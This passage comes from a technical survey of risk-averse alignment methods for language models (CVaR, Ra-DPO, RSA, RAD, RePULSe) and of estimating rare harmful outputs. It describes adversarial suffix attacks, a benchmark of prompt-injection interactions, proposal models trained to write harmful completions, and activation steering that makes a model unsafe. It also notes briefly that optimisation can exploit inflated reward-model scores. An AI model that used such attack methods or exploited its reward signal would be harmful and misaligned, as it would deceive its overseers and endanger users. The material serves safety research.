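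Suppose that at each of two points in an answer, the model independently picks a careless word with probability 0.1. If it does so both times, the answer is harmful and scores −100. Otherwise the answer scores 1. The harmful answer therefore has probability 0.01. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean score over the worst 10% of outcomes, which here is (0.01 × −100 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = −9.1.

Nested CVaR works backwards from the end. After a careless first word, the worst tenth of outcomes all have a careless second word, so this branch is worth −100. After a careful first word, the answer is worth 1. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes all have a careless first word, which is worth −100, so the whole answer is also worth −100.

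| Careless words needed for harm | Probability of harm | Average | Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −9.1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −9.1 | −100 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.899 | −0.01 | −100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | almost 1 | almost 1 | −100 |

Nested CVaR multiplies by 1/α at every point, which here cancels the factor of 0.1 each time. A developer who optimised it would therefore prefer a policy that always scored −99 to one that failed once in ten billion answers.

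Static CVaR at α = 0.01 can multiply a completion's probability by at most 100. For nested CVaR to have the same limit on a 500-token completion, its level at each token would have to be about 0.991. That level would allow a factor of only 1.6 for a 50-token answer but 10,000 for a 1,000-token one, so the degree of caution would depend on length. The actual factors can be smaller, because there is little probability to shift when one token is almost certain.

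### The loss that Ra-DPO minimises

Ra-DPO does not compute this nested value. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains on recorded pairs of completions and needs neither a reward model nor new samples. DPO takes the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward, which gives $R=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term with Z(x) is the same for both completions of a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(u)$, with $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and

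$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the completion people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

Ra-DPO adds a measure of drift from the reference model. At each prefix $s_t$ of a recorded completion y, it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token z:

$$D(y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}{\pi(z\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

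Φ is the risk measure, either CVaR or entropic risk. If Φ is the plain average, D is a sum of KL divergences, which an earlier method called TDPO (token-level DPO) uses. The second of Ra-DPO's two versions has the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(u-\eta\,[\beta D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w)]\big),$$

where η weights the drift term and the gradient ignores $D(y_w)$. The drift term therefore holds the policy close to the reference model along rejected completions. The first version sets η to 1 and lets the gradient pass through both terms, so it also rewards drift along the preferred ones.

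This loss is no longer nested, because D adds up one risk value per token and no risk value enters the calculation of another. Drift at 500 similar positions counts 500 times as much as drift at one, rather than multiplying from step to step as in the table above. In that example, a policy identical to the reference model has D = 0 however often it writes the harmful answer.

The derivation expresses a completion's reward as a sum of token-level advantages by adding and subtracting the same risk values, which leaves the reward unchanged. The preference labels therefore contain the same information about harm as in ordinary DPO and do not reintroduce risk.

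### Drift from the reference model

The risk in Ra-DPO is thus drift from the reference model, and the kind of drift that counts depends on the risk measure Φ. Zhang and colleagues use CVaR settings from 0.95 to 0.99. By the definition in their appendix, these correspond to α between 0.05 and 0.01, with the tail at the highest log-ratios. Those belong to tokens that the reference model would sometimes write and the trained policy almost never does. Their entropic formula, as printed, gives most weight to the opposite change, where the policy writes a token much more often than the reference model does.

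The table shows what two changes at a single position would add to D:

| Change in one token's probability | Average (TDPO) | CVaR, α = 0.01 | Entropic risk, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 4.6 | 0.008 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 6.4 |

The CVaR version reacts strongly when the policy drops a token, but hardly at all when a very rare token becomes 10,000 times as likely. This protects abilities the reference model already has but does little to prevent new rare harms. It can even work against safety, because the rejected completion in safety data is usually the harmful one, and there the drift term resists removing the tokens that made it harmful.

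Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They write that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because its goal is to protect the model's reasoning and decision-making. For safety they recommend adding risk awareness to methods that model costs separately.

Their experiments accordingly measure drift and general quality. They trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. In most settings, Ra-DPO ranked recorded pairs at least as accurately as TDPO and drifted less. Over three random seeds on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was comparable to the baseline's and more stable, and its drift was consistently low.

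They also compared the Pythia models with a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Corrected for answer length, the win rates were 44.7% for DPO, 52.2% and 53.0% for the two versions of TDPO, and 53.9% and 55.7% for the two versions of Ra-DPO. The judge appears to have been an open model with 12 billion parameters. A small Pythia model should not beat GPT-4 more than half the time, so this judge probably could not distinguish good answers from poor ones, and differences of two or three points mean little.

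### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

The same group then added safety labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, extend SACPO, a method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that trains a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. The new method, RSA, starts from an objective that does concern harm. It maximises a risk-adjusted reward while limiting a risk-adjusted cost, and for a given multiplier λ the best next-token probabilities are

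$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q^c(s,a)}{(1+\lambda)\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Q^r$ and $Q^c$ are the nested-risk values of reward and cost after token a. RSA splits this optimum into two training stages. The split is exact only if the helpfulness stage uses a KL weight of (1+λ)β, but Zhang and colleagues define that stage with a weight of β.

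The cost value $Q^c$ then drops out of training, as the reward does in DPO. The safety stage uses Ra-DPO's second loss, with the safer completion as $y_w$ and the helpfulness-trained model as the reference model, so Φ now measures drift from that model. The only data on harm are labels of which completion in a pair is safer, so a pair with a catastrophic completion counts no more than a pair with an insult. In a practical variant, Zhang and colleagues fix a deliberately large λ and then average the parameters of the helpfulness-trained and safety-trained models.

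Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 comparisons and compared RSA with SACPO, DPO, Ra-DPO and the published Safe RLHF models. DeepSeek-R1 judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than the other methods, and its harmlessness scores varied less within each category of harm. They interpret the narrower spread as control of rare, severe failures. But if each of the 83 answers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic, there would be only about an 8% chance of seeing any catastrophic answer, so the test provides little evidence about failures that rare.

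A second test used R-Judge, a benchmark of multi-turn interactions, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. The results below are for interactions with injection attacks, which hide malicious instructions in the material the model reads. Recall is the share of unsafe interactions the model flagged, and specificity is the share of safe ones it did not flag. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that were correct.

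| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe interactions. On such a set, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than every method in the table except the two versions of RSA. The CVaR version of RSA improved on the base model in both recall and specificity. However, the test measures how well a model recognises danger, not how well it avoids giving harmful answers. The baselines also don't include RSA with an ordinary KL term, so the gain over SACPO may come from token-level control of drift rather than the emphasis on the tail.

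Neither Ra-DPO nor RSA offers a guarantee against harms that are absent from the preference data. Φ covers every possible next token at each recorded prefix, so the loss extends one token beyond the recorded text, but it includes no information about what follows that token. If a catastrophic completion departs from the recorded ones in its first few tokens, training changes that completion's probability only through generalisation from other examples.

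### Stochastic dominance

The second approach uses a stricter way to compare policies. One cost distribution is better than another by first-order stochastic dominance if, for every threshold c, it has no greater probability of a cost above c. Equivalently, each of its quantiles is no higher. In the next table, every policy writes four equally likely completions, with their costs in ascending order:

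| Policy | Costs | Average | Dominates the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 1, 2, 10 | 3.25 | – |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 8 | 2.5 | yes |
| D | −6, −6, −6, 12 | −1.5 | no |

Policy D has by far the lowest average cost, but it raises the probability of a cost above 10 from zero to one quarter. A limit on the average cost would still favour D because of the safety compensation described earlier. Policy C is no worse than the reference at any quantile, so its CVaR is no worse at any α, and the developer does not have to choose a risk level in advance. The drawback is that many pairs of policies, such as C and D, cannot be ranked this way.

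### RAD and its one-sided constraint

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply this idea in a method called RAD, for risk-sensitive alignment via dominance. RAD maximises the usual KL-penalised reward, subject to a minimum total improvement over the reference model's costs:

$$I(\pi)=\int_0^1\big(q_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)-q_\pi(\tau)\big)_+\,d\tau\ \ge\ m.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the cost at quantile $\tau$ and $m$ is the required improvement, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 10. The constraint applies to the distribution of costs pooled across all prompts.

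This constraint is weaker than dominance because it averages the improvements across quantiles and counts any worsening as zero. Policy C's improvement is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. Policy D's is (6 + 7 + 8 + 0)/4 = 5.25, seven times as much, although D does not dominate the reference. If D's worst completion had a cost of 1,000 instead of 12, its improvement would still be 5.25. D's average cost would then be 245.5, so it would fail even Safe RLHF's limit on average cost.

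Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. The constraint therefore guarantees a fall of at least m only if no quantile gets worse. They write that the deteriorations typically approach zero near convergence, but the constraint does not require this. Limiting the deteriorations would enforce dominance more directly.

### From sorted costs to a gradient

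RAD has to turn a comparison of two sets of sampled costs into a training signal for individual completions:

1. Sample completions from the policy and the reference model, score them with the cost model, and compute N quantiles for each.
2. Match the two sets by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up their probability. Pairing a policy cost x with a reference cost y has a price of $(y-x)_+$, and the total price of the cheapest pairing equals I(π).
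3. Add a small term that spreads the pairing over neighbouring quantiles, so that the total price changes smoothly. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the pairing matrix until their totals are correct.
4. Compute $g_i$, the rate at which lowering the policy's i-th quantile $q_i$ would increase the improvement.
5. Add $\lambda\sum_i g_i\,\mathbf 1\{c\le q_i\}$ to the reward of a completion with cost c, where λ is the multiplier on the constraint.

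RAD updates the multiplier as Safe RLHF does. It then trains the policy on the adjusted rewards with a simple policy gradient, using two completions per prompt and no critic.

The formula in step 5, as printed, omits a factor that matters for severe harms. Where costs are sparse, moving a little probability across a quantile shifts the quantile a long way, so each $g_i$ should be divided by the density of costs at $q_i$. The same density appears in the derivation of the CVaR gradient. Without this division, the bonus depends on a completion's rank and not on its cost. If all quantiles have improved and have equal weight, the bonus is λ times the share of completions that cost at least as much. The worst of 1,000 completions then receives 0.001λ whether its cost is 12 or 1,000. With the division, the bonus would fall steadily as the cost rose.

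### Choosing which quantiles count

A developer can emphasise the tail by putting a weight w(τ) inside the integral. Weights that never fall as τ rises give the spectral risk measures described earlier, including the plain average and CVaR. As before, the constraint guarantees an improvement in the chosen measure only if the weighted deteriorations are zero.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reward and cost models based on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They gave Safe RLHF a comparable target, an average cost of at most −10, since the starting model's average was about zero. The last column shows the share of test answers that the cost model judged safe, with the standard deviation over three runs in percentage points:

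| Method | Weight w(τ) | Weight on the worst 1% | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | – | – | 93% ± 0 |
| RAD, uniform | 1 | 1% | 92% ± 5 |
| RAD, linear | 2τ | 2% | 94% ± 3 |
| RAD, power | 3τ² | 3% | 96% ± 1 |
| RAD, exponential | 3e^{3τ}/(e³ − 1) | 3.1% | 96% ± 1 |
| RAD, CVaR | 10 above τ = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10% | 97% ± 0 |

The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time, so Safe RLHF had already achieved most of the possible gain. RAD differs from Safe RLHF in both its training algorithm and its constraint, so comparing the RAD versions with each other is more informative. Safety rises from 92% to 97% as the weight on the tail increases, although the uniform version varies a lot between runs. A version that targeted a single quantile near the 90% level did worst, at 88% ± 10.

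As expected from a risk-averse objective, the CVaR version clearly reduced the CVaR of cost compared with Safe RLHF, but its average cost was slightly higher and its answers had a lower win rate under the reward model. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The same cost model was used to guide training and to score safety, so harms it misses would not show up in these results.

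GPT-4o-mini served as an independent judge in a test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The power version gave the less harmful answer in 30.4% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 20.7%, and the rest were ties. The exponential version's figures were 28.0% and 19.9%. The CVaR version's lead, 28.6% to 24.9%, was within the variation between runs, and the uniform version did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The benefit of putting moderate weight on the tail therefore seems to carry over to new prompts, at least for common harms.

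### Guarantees beyond the sample

Even exact dominance guarantees only that harms of every severity are no more frequent than under the reference model, so a policy can still produce the one-in-a-million catastrophes that the reference model produces. Because RAD pools all prompts, the policy can also become more dangerous on one kind of prompt if it improves enough on another. RAD estimates the quantiles from samples, so a catastrophe that appears in neither model's sample has no effect on the constraint.

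*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses sampling error. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model under a pessimistic limit on cost. The trained model must then pass a safety test, which uses held-out data to calculate an upper confidence bound on its cost. This gives a guarantee with a stated probability, which RAD, Ra-DPO and RSA all lack. But the bound applies to the average cost, so a model like policy D could still pass the test.

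## Rare completions in training batches and in evaluations

A training step with 512 prompts and 16 completions of each has 8,192 samples. A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 appears about 0.8 times per step on average, and 44% of steps contain no such failure. A failure with probability one in a million appears about once in 122 steps. Published runs are similar in size. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on mathematics models of 4 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps, with up to 8,192 completions per step. The largest runs had about 4.1 million completions each, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about four times per run.

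### Mediocre answers at large α, empty tails at small α

At α = 0.1, CVaR training uses only the worst 819 of the 8,192 completions, and nearly all of them are mediocre rather than catastrophic. If these mediocre completions fall below the threshold b by 0.5 points on average, their shortfalls total about 409 points. A single catastrophic completion that scores 100 points below b then supplies about a fifth of the total weight in the CVaR gradient. If the reward model scores it only 3 points below b, its share is 0.7%, and the mediocre completions determine almost all of the update.

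Lowering α removes the mediocre answers but leaves few samples. If the shortfalls below b inside the tail have mean m and variance v, the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives a CVaR estimate from N samples a variance of approximately

$$\frac{v+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha N}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of samples in the tail. The table applies the formula to a batch of 8,192, assuming a smooth, exponential tail with m = v = 1:

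| Risk level α | Completions in the tail | Standard error of CVaR | Share of the tail that a 1-in-10,000 failure fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 819 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | formula breaks down | 100% |

CVaR is easier to estimate when the tail is smooth. Policy A scores −100 once in a thousand completions and 1 otherwise, so its true CVaR at α = 0.01 is −9.1. A batch of 1,000 completions contains no catastrophe 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one catastrophe and give the correct estimate. The rest contain two or more and give −19.2 or lower.

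### Failures that never appear in the data

A distributional critic does not solve this problem, because it learns from the same samples. If no completion in its training data scored −100, the best fit to those data assigns zero probability to −100. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a predictor of the chance that a failure will eventually follow a given prefix. Before the first token, this chance equals the failure rate itself, so learning an accurate predictor is at least as hard as estimating that rate. Ordinary sampling produces, on average, only one failure per 1/p completions, where p is the failure rate.

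A CVaR loss likewise has no term for a completion that was never sampled. Training can still make such a completion less likely indirectly, by raising the probability of other completions or by suppressing similar ones. Zhao and colleagues found a hint of the second effect in preliminary tests. They wanted to prevent scores below −5, and penalising every score below −3 worked better than penalising only those below −5 (their text omits the minus signs). This supports a moderate α if the mediocre answers in the tail resemble the catastrophic ones, as rude answers may resemble cruel ones. Dull answers probably have little in common with instructions for a weapon.

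The direct signal also fades as training succeeds. Suppose a single parameter z sets the odds of a bad completion, so that p/(1 − p) = e^z, and a bad completion scores Δ points less than a good one. With step size η, gradient ascent on the average reward lowers z by about ηΔp per step when p is small. The failure rate then falls by about ηΔp² per step, which gives

$$\frac1{p_t}\approx\frac1{p_0}+\eta\Delta t.$$

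Reducing the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes 9,000/(ηΔ) steps, and the next tenfold reduction takes ten times as long. CVaR with a fixed threshold multiplies the effect of each failure by 1/α, which speeds up both stages, but the second still takes ten times as long. Real networks and optimisers are more complicated, but the formula matches the quick early fall and very slow later progress that Zhao and colleagues saw in PPO.

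Methods that save computation can remove the training signal from rare failures altogether. Kim and colleagues first sample a few completions of each prompt, then use the remaining samples on prompts with mixed results. If all of a prompt's trial completions are correct, the method drops it from later sampling. On mathematics, plain GRPO needed up to 1.9 times as many completions to reach the same accuracy. In safety training, a prompt that fails once in 10,000 completions would show no failures in 16 trial completions 99.8% of the time, and the method would then drop it.

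### How RePULSe finds bad completions

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences) so that training keeps including bad completions. It trains a second language model, the proposal model, to generate them, and then lowers the policy's probability of generating them. Unlike CeSoR, which samples dangerous conditions more often, RePULSe changes which tokens are sampled after a given prompt.

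The proposal model tries to imitate a target distribution tilted towards low reward:

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa R(x,y)}.$$

Here π is the current policy and κ > 0 sets the strength of the tilt. The target gives more probability to completions that score badly and to those the policy is relatively likely to write, so training concentrates on the more plausible failures. For example, if the policy writes a completion scoring −1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes completions scoring 1, the target with κ = 5 puts 96% of its probability on the bad completion.

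One training step runs as follows:

1. For each prompt, the proposal model q writes several completions, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each completion an importance weight proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa R}/q(y\mid x)$, and scales the weights for each prompt to sum to one.
3. An update brings q closer to the target σ.
4. The policy writes its own completions, and the algorithm computes an ordinary policy gradient from them.
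5. The policy's update adds a second gradient, which lowers the log-probability of the completions from q in proportion to their importance weights.

The weights correct for the difference between q and σ. In the example, suppose q produces the good and the bad completion equally often and a group of four contains two of each. Each bad completion then gets a weight of 0.478 and each good one 0.022, so the second gradient acts almost entirely on the bad ones.

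With w as the strength of the added loss, the expected direction of the policy update is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-w\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term follows from the entropic risk $\rho_\kappa(R)$ described earlier, whose gradient is $-\frac1\kappa\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\nabla\log\pi]$. With exact sampling, RePULSe would therefore maximise the average reward plus $w\kappa$ times the entropic risk of each prompt. Risk-averse objectives of this kind predate RePULSe, which adds a way to find the completions they depend on.

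In the one-parameter model, the added loss lowers z by about ηw per step however small p becomes, as long as σ consists mostly of bad completions. Each tenfold reduction in p then takes the same number of steps. This constant rate ends once p falls to about $e^{-\kappa\Delta}$, because good completions then make up half of σ. With κ = 5 and Δ = 2, that happens at a failure rate of about 1 in 22,000, so reaching rarer failures requires a larger κ.

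To cover many kinds of failure, Zhao and colleagues train q by minimising KL(σ‖q), which heavily penalises q for missing any part of the target. If they minimised KL(q‖σ) instead, q could concentrate on a single kind of bad completion. They also tried adding a loss that compared each bad completion's score with the target's average score, but this made bad completions more likely if they were not the very worst. Using the wrong baseline in the CVaR gradient causes the same problem. A target that kept only completions below a fixed score generally did worse than the exponential tilt, because it gives no signal when no sample falls below the cut-off.

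### Results and limits of RePULSe

In the DistilGPT2 toy test, computing the exact probability of a bad word took one evaluation of the model for the first token and about 50,000 for the second, one for each possible first token. RePULSe, which did best in this test, kept lowering that probability throughout training.

Without a KL penalty, typical final outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the toxicity classifier scored well. With a heavy KL penalty (β = 10), the model wrote phrases such as "college professor" and "world leader". RePULSe still reached a lower failure probability than a baseline with an extra penalty on low rewards, with a similar average return.

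The two larger experiments trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| KL weight β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Completions per batch | 250 | 80 |
| Test completions per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
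| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples from two models, so each policy update takes roughly twice as much computation. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so the baselines went through the prompts four times and RePULSe twice, with half as many policy updates. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad completions. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared where bad completions were rarest. The advantage was larger when the methods made equal numbers of updates.

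One baseline kept the added loss but used the policy itself in place of the learned proposal model q. In expectation, this subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows exponentially as the reward falls, but low-scoring completions still have to be sampled from the policy by chance. RePULSe did better than this baseline at low failure rates, so the learned proposal model seems to account for at least part of the gain.

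Zhao and colleagues also report CVaR, which they use only for evaluation, at much smaller α than other language-model studies (0.0001 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger). At α = 0.0001, the tail contains five of each trained model's 50,000 test completions, so the comparison depends on averaging over ten runs.

Another test attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a ten-token suffix to provoke a harmful answer. An attack succeeded if at least one of 1,000 completions scored as bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts.

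The high KL penalties favour RePULSe in this comparison because they let the baselines nearly finish learning, so extra updates helped them little. With lower penalties, RePULSe could beat baselines that had also gone through the prompts twice, but it was far behind those that had done so four times. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake these with enough computation, but they did not test this.

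Scale is a more basic limit, since the largest policy had one billion parameters and generated at most 100 tokens. A better-trained model that seldom fails would give q few bad completions to learn from at the start, which is the original sampling problem. The importance weights also use the reward model's scores, so RePULSe cannot target failures that the reward model does not score as bad. A capable q would also be a harmful model that a developer would have to keep secure.

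### What a clean test can show

Rare failures are as hard to measure as they are to train against. If a model's failure rate is p, the chance that n independent completions contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If a test of 3,000 completions finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million completions without a failure. The evaluation of RSA used 83 provocative prompts with one answer each, so it could not have shown a failure rate below 3.5% at the same confidence level, even if every answer had been safe.

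Comparing two policies takes even more data. Suppose a new method halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With 240,000 completions from each policy, the expected counts are 24 and 12, and the expected difference is only twice its standard error. For a one-in-a-million failure, the same comparison takes 24 million completions from each policy. Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble those in deployment and that the judge recognises every failure.

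### Estimating rare outputs by importance sampling

Importance weights can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure rate. An evaluator samples completions from a model q that fails more often than the tested model π, and weights each failure by π(y|x)/q(y|x), the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing completion y to prompt x. If q writes a particular harmful completion once in 100 attempts and π writes it once in a million, each appearance has a weight of one ten-thousandth. The sum of the weights divided by the total number of samples is an unbiased estimate of π's failure rate, provided that q can produce every failure that π can.

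Yang and colleagues give the variance of this estimate. Relative to the square of the true rate, it is

$$\frac1N\Big[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\Big],$$

where r is the failure rate of q and χ² measures how unevenly q has amplified the different ways of failing. For ordinary sampling, r = p and χ² = 0, so estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% takes about 100 million completions. A q that failed half the time and amplified every failure equally would need 100.

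Uneven amplification is dangerous because it can go undetected. If q has learned to give one kind of harmful advice and almost never produces another, a finite sample will probably contain only the first kind. The weights then look stable even though the estimate is too low. Yang and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from the observed weights whether the sample has missed other failures.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set up an early benchmark for this kind of estimate. Each method had to estimate how often random input would make a particular token the top prediction of a transformer with one, two or four layers, using about 65,000 model calls. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

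Two importance-sampling methods, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, gave the best results. The next best method extrapolated from the model's internal activations. It split each activation vector into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them across samples, turning n samples into n² artificial ones.

The second approach is less accurate but does not need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which means finding failures and training against them. Training a model to lower an estimate based on activations could in principle reduce failures that no search has found, but Wu and Hilton did not test this.

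Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the errors on the same benchmark. The importance-sampling estimates were often exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no trigger. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros by fitting a transformation to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. The activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

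Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the event's probability through a series of easier thresholds in activation space. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method scored better because it tended to overestimate. A developer auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer that kind of error.

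More recent work estimates the probability of whole harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it complied with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

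To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless examples. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can blend the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after a few tokens. The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

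The estimates also depend strongly on wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million. One of 25 ordinary rephrasings raised it to 28%. The lowest figures are uncertain because a check with 10,000 samples cannot confirm them, but the change is too large to judge a model safely from a single wording. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model, which makes mistakes.

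Yang and colleagues reached rarer outputs by training q. Their method changes the weights of a copy of the model to increase a differentiable signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a command the failure requires, while a penalty limits how far the copy drifts from the original. It needs no examples of the failure. They tested it with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion.

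The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of q, for events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value, or a factor of 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a training method has halved a failure rate.

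### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

An evaluation can also miss failures because it contains too few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour and extrapolate to the riskiest prompts in a larger set. Let Q_n be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n,

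$$\log\frac1n\approx a\,\psi_n+c,\qquad \psi_n=-\log(-\log Q_n),$$

with constants a and c. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the evaluation and extend it. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

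The tests of this forecasting method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of up to 90,000. Most of them measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. The method's forecasts of the worst prompt's risk missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts. The method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

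These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. The line is also fitted to only ten prompts, so it is sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to obtain the probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later used it. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their rephrased requests to reliably predict how likely the remaining 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk.

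### From the worst tenth to one in a million

Training studies have worked with much larger tails than those that matter in deployment. The last column of the table shows how many completions would put 100 in the tail:

| Source of the risk level | Tail | Completions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Chaudhary and colleagues | worst 20% to 40% | 250 to 500 |
| Training, lowest level of Liu and colleagues | worst 10% | 1,000 |
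| Training, CVaR version of RAD | worst 10% | 1,000 |
| Evaluation only, Zhao and colleagues, larger model | worst 0.3% | 33,000 |
| Evaluation only, Zhao and colleagues, smaller model | worst 0.01% | 1 million |
| A one-in-a-million failure | worst 0.0001% | 100 million |

At 8,192 completions per step, 100 million completions take about 12,200 steps, or about 24 runs of the length Kim and colleagues used. To train directly against failures this rare, a developer would have to make them thousands of times more frequent during sampling. RePULSe attempts this for models of up to one billion parameters, on failures that still occur very roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 300 times.

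## Reward-model error in the tail

The calculations so far assume that the score R is the true value of a completion. In practice R comes from a reward model, whose errors affect a tail objective such as CVaR differently from an average. CVaR gives no protection against a catastrophic completion that scores well. Harmless text that scores badly distorts CVaR more than it distorts the average, and optimizing CVaR prevents only some ways of exploiting inflated scores.

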